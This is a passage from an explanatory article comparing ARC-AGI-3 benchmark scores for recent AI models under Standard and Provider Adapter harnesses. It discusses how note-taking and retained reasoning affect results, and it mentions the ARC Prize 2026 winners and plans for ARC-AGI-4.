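| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (presumably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from the unlabeled list. It is almost certainly a Provider Adapter score, because the model's Standard score is 81.2%, and GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon each appear on the list with the higher of their two scores. The list has 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 96.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 72.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it isn't clear which harness produced these scores.

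Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5, the two models at the center of the July dispute, has a listed Provider Adapter score, so it is unknown which would do better on the hidden games with its own provider's memory features. Their Standard scores aren't perfectly comparable either, because ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at high effort.

The ranking of the newest models depends on the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 scores highest with the Standard harness, 10.9 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores highest with the Provider Adapter harness. The four Provider Adapter scores in the table are within 2.5 points of each other, less than two games' worth, so they no longer help much in judging which model is best. The same models' Standard scores still differ widely, from 49.8% to 81.2%, but they partly measure how well each model takes notes.

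The gap between the harnesses also differs by company. It is 47.7 points for Gemini 4 Argon, 29.7 for GPT-6.2 Astra and, if the 97.7% is a Provider Adapter score, 16.5 for Claude Fable 5.2. This fits ARC Prize's observation in June that Claude models wrote down more of their thinking than GPT and Gemini models did. But these models are newer, each score comes from one run, and Fable 5.2 may be better at working out the rules again.

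ARC-AGI-3 is still difficult for many smaller models. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%. The list doesn't include the harness, so these could be Standard scores, and either model might do much better with its reasoning retained.

Custom harnesses can also help open models a great deal. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's 2026 competition with a score of 72.56% on the fully private games, using an open-source system that runs offline. Fox and colleagues won the competition's paper track with their searchable log. However, Chollet's rule would keep a harness built for ARC-AGI-3 out of the official model scores. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas.
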